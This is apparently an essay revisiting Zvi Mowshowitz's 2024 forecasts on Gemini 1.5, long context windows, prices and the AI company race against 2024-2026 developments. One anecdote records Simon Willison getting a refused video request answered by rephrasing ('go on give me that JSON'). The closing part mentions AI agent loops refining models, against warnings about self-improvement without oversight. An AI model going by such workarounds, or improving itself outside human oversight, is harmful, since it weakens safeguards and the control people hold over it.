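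He considered Ethan Mollick more objective. Mollick inserted two anachronisms into *The Great Gatsby* and asked three models to find them. GPT-4 failed. Claude found them but also made things up. Gemini found both and also flagged the "Swastika Holding Company", which is in Fitzgerald's original. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the swastika was a fashionable symbol in the 1920s, so the name looks out of place only to a modern reader.

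This is better evidence than the needle test because no search term will find an anachronism. But the novel is only about 50,000 words long and fits in the windows of all three models, so Gemini won by making better use of the text rather than by having a larger window.

Mollick's other trials used much more of the context window. *Strategies for an Accelerating Future* (2024) describes how he gave the model over 1,000 pages of his academic work. In less than a minute, it summarized his themes and supported them with quotations. Because the work was his own, he was unusually well placed to check the answer, and he found only small mistakes, such as a correct quotation credited to the wrong file. The model also worked out how to play an obscure game from a 352-page rulebook. According to Mowshowitz, it was the first AI to manage to create a character by those rules.

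Simon Willison filmed one of his bookshelves for seven seconds and asked for a list of the books. The model named 21, including one with a toy squirrel covering almost all of its title. It also listed a book he doesn't own. When he filmed a shelf of cookbooks, the model refused, and the safety filter marked the content as dangerous, apparently because of the word "cocktail". It refused again after he turned the filters down, but complied when he wrote "go on give me that JSON" (a format for structured data). Willison pointed out that a longer input is more likely to set off a filter.

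He also inferred that the model looks at one still frame per second of video, since a single image used 258 tokens and his clips used about that many per second. At that rate, an hour of video takes 928,800 tokens, which explains why Google gave an hour as the limit. The model misses anything that happens between frames. Mowshowitz looked forward to feeding it a two-hour film, but that would take about 1.86 million tokens, nearly twice what the preview allowed.

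The worst result he reported was a summary of a long video that left out key points and got the final outcome wrong. One user was impressed that the model could produce it within a minute, and others were unimpressed by the mistakes. Mowshowitz agreed with both sides and added that most other summaries he had seen were much better.

### The archive and the long window since

Mowshowitz considered the long window a bigger change than it looked. He wrote that earlier models' recall suffered anywhere near the limit, but with Gemini 1.5 "you really can use at least a lot of the million tokens." He was most excited about searching his own archive of more than 50 weekly columns. He wanted to ask for everything he had said about a topic, or whether he had ever mentioned it. Searching the columns one by one for a half-remembered passage was hardly worth the effort. Every's *I Spent a Week With Gemini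 Pro 1.5* (2024) describes a reviewer doing something similar with all the passages he had highlighted in his reading.

By May he was calmer about the window. He still listed it as Gemini's big advantage, but wrote that only a tiny minority of uses needed even a major fraction of the one to two million tokens then available.

As Mowshowitz expected, long windows have since become normal, and plain recall has largely stopped being a problem for the best long-window models. Qin and colleagues list Gemini 3.8 Flash, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra among the models that accept up to a million tokens. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on inputs of 512,000 tokens, and all were close to perfect at finding facts.

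Harder uses of a long text have improved less. The same five models did badly when they had to keep track of changes. In one task, a long list of moves swaps cups on 100 tables, and the model must identify where the balls on one table end up. The models often did no better than a naive guess. Yen and colleagues had told them not to solve such tasks by writing code, so a model working normally would do better. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports a similar split. GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on many of its basic tasks, but their scores collapsed as the tasks got harder.

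When a model searches an archive, whether the relevant passages are together or scattered matters most. Qin and colleagues put 6,550 questions to four models, with texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Longer texts lowered the models' scores only a little when the evidence for an answer was in one place, but sharply when it was scattered. "Where did I discuss this paper?" is the easier kind of question, but Mowshowitz also wanted everything he had ever said about a topic, which will usually be scattered over many columns.

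His other question, whether he had ever mentioned something, carries a different risk, which is that the model may invent a mention. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) includes questions about things that don't appear in the documents. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6, a Chinese model, invented answers to nearly three quarters of them. Average performance across the 11 models tested at every length fell by 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.6 is well behind the current best models, but a user who asks whether an archive contains something should still check a "yes" against the text.

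One result favors his plan of giving the model everything. *AgentLongBench* (2026) compared models given the full record of a long task in their context with models that used a separate memory system to fetch the relevant parts. Models with the full record scored higher at most lengths, because the puzzles depended on every earlier clue and the memory systems lost some. But not all models handled long records equally well. Grok-4.1 scored above 50 up to 2 million tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had dropped below 40 by 1 million and GPT-4.1 below 30.

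### Documents in place of training

Mowshowitz's most ambitious idea was to use the window as a substitute for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a specific task. A user would put in up to a million words of examples and ask the model to respond in their style or copy their way of thinking. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people would have to try it. He expected it to fail until models reached some level of recall and understanding, and then suddenly work.

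The Kalamang results are encouraging in that a model learned a good deal from examples in its context, but they give less reason to add more text, since a small part of the book did nearly as well as the whole. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new knowledge from a text and apply it, found that every model did worse as the text got longer. Letting the models reason for longer helped more of them on long texts than on short ones, but didn't remove the decline.

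The nearest test of Mowshowitz's idea is a chess task from Yen and colleagues. The model reads many games by one strong player and must predict that player's next move in a position the player has never faced. More games should make the player's style easier to learn. On this and similar tasks, scores sometimes rose at moderate lengths but fell as the input grew longer. Near-perfect recall evidently wasn't the threshold he had in mind. For now, a user who wants a model to imitate a body of work may get better results by giving it a good selection than the whole archive.

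## February 2024 to December 2026: his forecasts for Google and OpenAI, and what happened

Mowshowitz thought Google had trained Gemini until it could just match its competitors and had then released it immediately. On The Cognitive Revolution, he supposed Google had also released the smaller Gemini Pro as soon as it reached the level of GPT-3.5 cheaply. A rushed launch would explain the bugs he had run into in Gemini Advanced. He pictured an executive on the phone insisting on launching even though 1.5 was almost ready. Something similar had happened to him at a game company, where management ordered a launch on a Friday and wouldn't wait until Monday.

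His other guess was that separate teams each announced a product when it was ready, which could have happened without that phone call. Both guesses could be true, but only the one about the phone call implies that Google hurried. He had no inside information about either.

Google did something similar in October 2026. Huxiu reported that Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to paying users and announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later, which led one user to wish it had skipped Argon. This is weak evidence that the 2024 releases followed separate schedules rather than reflecting a one-time emergency.

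### Were Google's models already better than GPT-4?

In his post on Gemini 1.5, Mowshowitz inferred that Google's underlying models were already better than GPT-4 and that Google was behind only on features and details. He expected Google to catch up on those quickly and then have an advantage "at least until GPT-5 shows up," because it had its own chips and links to Gmail and other services.

Part of his argument doesn't work. He credited mixture of experts with much of the improvement from 1.0 to 1.5, but he thought GPT-4 probably used the same design. If both companies used it, the design could explain why 1.5 Pro was better than 1.0 Pro, but not why Gemini would be better than GPT-4.

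A more charitable reading is that Google still had room to improve. If Ultra had matched GPT-4 without mixture of experts, as he supposed, adding that technique to a model of Ultra's size should have put Google ahead. He told Labenz that Google "hadn't finished their work", whereas OpenAI had made GPT-4 as good as it knew how and moved on to GPT-5. But Google used the improvement to match Ultra with less compute, and never released a 1.5 Ultra, which would have shown how much the technique could improve a larger model.

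GPT-4 was also older than its release date suggests, because OpenAI had held it back for about half a year. Mowshowitz pointed this out and added that Google had no comparable stock of unreleased work. A Google model beating GPT-4 in February 2024 would therefore have been little evidence of which company was ahead in unreleased work.

He and Labenz disagreed about how much OpenAI had done with GPT-4 in the meantime. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had added features, such as custom instructions and memory, while the core model had if anything become worse. Labenz replied that the price had fallen by 60%, the context window had grown, and GPT-4 Turbo was clearly ahead of earlier versions on the LMSYS leaderboard. Mowshowitz answered that the leaderboard rewarded some of the habits he disliked. He may be right, but this made his view hard to test, because the leaderboard's anonymous votes were the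 best public evidence of what people preferred.

Google's later models partly support the idea that its raw ability was ahead of its products. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, felt that Gemini 3 Pro could be much smarter than its rivals but was often held back by strange errors. For example, it treated events more recent than its training data as an elaborate hypothetical. Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, complained that the model was likely to make up an answer when it didn't have one and reversed itself too readily. If these were the "details" he meant in 2024, Google was still catching up on them two years later.

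### Sora and the image generator

Mowshowitz thought people were overlooking Gemini 1.5 because so much else was going on. On the same day that Google announced 1.5 Pro, OpenAI announced Sora, a model that generates videos of up to a minute from a written description. Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had kept Sora ready for the next time a competitor had exciting news. He admitted that he had no evidence, and Labenz told him that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had denied it. "He would, wouldn't he?" Mowshowitz replied. Labenz was more inclined to believe Altman, because Altman's public statements before GPT-4's release had matched what Labenz saw when he tested the model early.

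Mowshowitz thought Sora had drawn attention away from Gemini 1.5 "rather unfairly". He considered Sora a large technical advance, but he had never wanted to generate a video and doubted that people could get the particular shots they needed. OpenAI didn't open Sora to the public until December 2024, so in February it wasn't competing with Gemini for users.

Google caused the other distraction itself. Users noticed that Gemini's image generator often refused to depict white people, even in historical scenes where nearly everyone would have been white. Google stopped it from generating images of people, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's text and image responses had been "completely unacceptable". Mowshowitz wrote about the affair at length, separately from his review of 1.5. He noted that Google's share price had fallen only 1.5% over five days. He thought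 1.5 Pro should have raised investors' opinion of the company, but that they had not reacted to it either.

### GPT-4's quality at GPT-3.5's price

Besides the long context window, Mowshowitz saw two changes coming that few people had noticed. The first was that developers would soon get GPT-4-quality answers for about the price of GPT-3.5. At the time, nearly every application with many users ran on GPT-3.5 or something no better, and many published studies used models of that quality too. He thought most people's idea of a chatbot came from GPT-3.5.

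His forecast came true about five months later, though not because of 1.5 Pro. In May 2024 Google charged $3.50 per million input tokens for 1.5 Pro, even for short prompts, compared with 50 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In July, OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at 15 cents and reported that it beat the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard.

The price of a given level of ability has fallen much faster than the price of the best models. Willison (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens from 1 December 2026, twice its introductory price. GPT-4 Turbo had cost $10 and $30 in February 2024. But newer models tend to write much more before they answer, so comparing prices per token can be misleading. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task in the firm's tests, over twice as many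 as GPT-6 Astra.

### A better free chatbot

Second, Mowshowitz expected Google to offer a clearly better free chatbot than OpenAI. He assumed Google would put Gemini 1.5 into the free version. Since Google already reached so many people through its other products, he expected it to win a lot of the free chatbot market.

OpenAI moved first, giving free users limited access to GPT-4o, its new best model, in May 2024. Google reserved 1.5 Pro for Gemini Advanced subscribers and gave free users the smaller 1.5 Flash that July. The advantage he predicted therefore never appeared in the form he described.

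Google later offered more for free. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* lists Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship of November 2025, as free in the Gemini app, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* describes free access to that 2026 model up to a weekly limit. The Gemini app also gained many users. Google reported 650 million a month in November 2025, shortly after OpenAI had reported 800 million a week for ChatGPT. ChatGPT was still well ahead, since its monthly total must have been higher than its weekly one.

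In *On Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published in June 2024, Mowshowitz wondered how much the market cared about quality, when most people hadn't even realized they were using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4. If people don't notice the difference, a better free model might win users only slowly. Cost also limits what Google can give away. When it announced Carbon in October 2026, it restricted the model to selected users. Huxiu reported that Google was still working on a distilled version (a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one) that it could afford to offer to a billion people.

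### A Google lead until GPT-5

Mowshowitz told Labenz that, for his own purposes, Google had taken the lead among publicly available products. He assumed GPT-5 would immediately put OpenAI well ahead again.

He had left out Anthropic. In the interview he called its chatbot, Claude, "a step behind for most purposes" and said he used it mainly for long documents. Anthropic released Claude 3 less than two weeks after his post on Gemini 1.5. In *On Claude 3.0* (2024), he placed its largest version in the same class as GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced, and thought it might now be the best model for many practical uses. By 27 March that version had overtaken GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard. Willison (2024) wrote that for the first time the best models, both for advanced tasks and for low cost, came from a company other than OpenAI. The change Mowshowitz expected had come quickly, but it favoured Anthropic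 instead.

He quickly revised his view. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June, he expected only Google or OpenAI to threaten its position soon. Google did so in March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA*, lennxa quotes his verdict that people who mainly wanted reasoning or raw intelligence should now use Gemini. He still recommended Claude for ordinary coding and GPT-4o for images. Google therefore had a lead of sorts before GPT-5, about a year after he first announced one.

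GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 and didn't give OpenAI the substantial lead Mowshowitz had assumed. One reason is that OpenAI had already released much of the improvement in o1 and o3, models trained to reason at length before answering. On an index of general capability, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, according to figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reproduced in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes a recent acceleration in AI progress to reasoning models. Mowshowitz was right that OpenAI would make a large jump beyond GPT-4, but the jump came in stages, and competitors had time to respond to each.

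Since then, the lead has changed often. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported a near tie among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in January 2026. A few weeks later, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Google was four points ahead. The table tracks Google's best model on that index through the year. It gives ranks and gaps rather than scores because Artificial Analysis has changed the scale several times.

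| 2026 | Google's best model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro | Third, two points behind GPT-5.2 |
| February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | First, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| April | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tied for first with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Early September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tenth |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | First, one or two points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
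| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra |

Google lost the top position within three weeks of regaining it, although Artificial Analysis rated Neon slightly above Carbon. A forecast that one company will lead until another releases its next model now covers only weeks.

### Agents

Labenz asked when agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would really start to work. Mowshowitz said he would be surprised if "a GPT-five worthy of its name" didn't make them more or less work for people who knew how to use them. He imagined a smarter model with Gemini 1.5's long context window, plus software that let it check and correct its own mistakes, and asked why that wouldn't be enough.

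This was one of his better forecasts, though slightly too cautious. Programmers were already using agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code for real work in the months before GPT-5. By September 2026, such agents were routine enough for detailed price comparisons. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, described a test in which an agent must turn a short request into a working change to an existing program. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at an average cost of $2.36 per task, and Claude Opus 5, at $11.84, each succeeded in about 74% of runs.

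In 2024 Mowshowitz didn't foresee how much the competition would come to depend on coding agents. Google was slow to benefit from this change. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon second to Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, and the firm singled out this result because Google had historically done badly in that area.

He was also afraid of what else GPT-5 might be able to do. He compared its release to rolling a die and said he'd be surprised if every face were safe. Nothing catastrophic followed, but that doesn't show that the release carried no risk.

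Mowshowitz also expected developers to release models at GPT-4's level that anyone could download, once GPT-5 or Gemini 2 had advanced the frontier. He thought downloadable models would stay half a generation to a generation behind. Labenz was less sure, because few organizations could pay for the training. In July 2024, before either GPT-5 or Gemini 2 came out, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version was competitive with GPT-4. Mowshowitz was right that the expense wouldn't prevent such a release, but it came sooner than he expected.

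### The "right kind of race"

When Labenz asked whether the companies seemed to be coordinating or heading toward an arms race, Mowshowitz said Google was racing as fast as it could. But he took some comfort that Google seemed to be getting more out of smaller models and giving them longer context windows and more kinds of input, which made them more useful to ordinary people. He was more afraid of a race to build the biggest possible model, which would be the most likely to suddenly do something dangerous and unexpected. He said Google was in "the right kind of race in some sense", which he called both good news and bad news.

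In 2026 Google released four of its small Flash models in 106 days, while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Pichai had promised for June, still hadn't appeared in September. Google hadn't chosen to hold back, though. Shao relays a report that it had discarded candidates for the larger model because they weren't enough of an improvement on Flash. After Google's summer results, Lundy reported in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* that the company had also begun pretraining Gemini 4.

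A deeper problem with his distinction is that an efficiency gain that first appears in a small, useful product can also go into the next frontier model. If a new technique halves the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, a company can use it to offer the same model more cheaply, or it can spend as much as before and train a more capable one.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. A company can therefore advance the frontier without building the largest model it can afford. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so scale still matters.

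He also compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet their scores on the capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a much larger model than its predecessors, had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The gains came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. According to oaoage, Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining loss could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

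Mowshowitz already recognized part of this objection in February 2024. Later in the same interview, he cited 1.5 Pro as proof that a model might match GPT-4 without being as large, and he worried that this could help people with bad intentions. Labenz suspected that 1.5 Pro saved compute but still had a huge number of parameters, which would make it hard for such people to run a similar model. Even so, Mowshowitz treated Google's sale of an efficient model as reassuring, although the prospect of others copying that efficiency alarmed him.

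Developers have since used small models to try out the kind of AI development that worries Mowshowitz most. Google said that long-running loops of AI agents had helped evaluate and refine the models behind Gemini 3.8 Flash. Shao suggests that such loops may be easier to use on Flash than on Google's larger models, and reports that Flash takes less compute to modify, so several teams can test changes at once. Kaplan wrote that AI companies must avoid letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight. Google's loops may have had human oversight, but running them on a small, cheap model doesn't guarantee that Google will limit the methods to such models.
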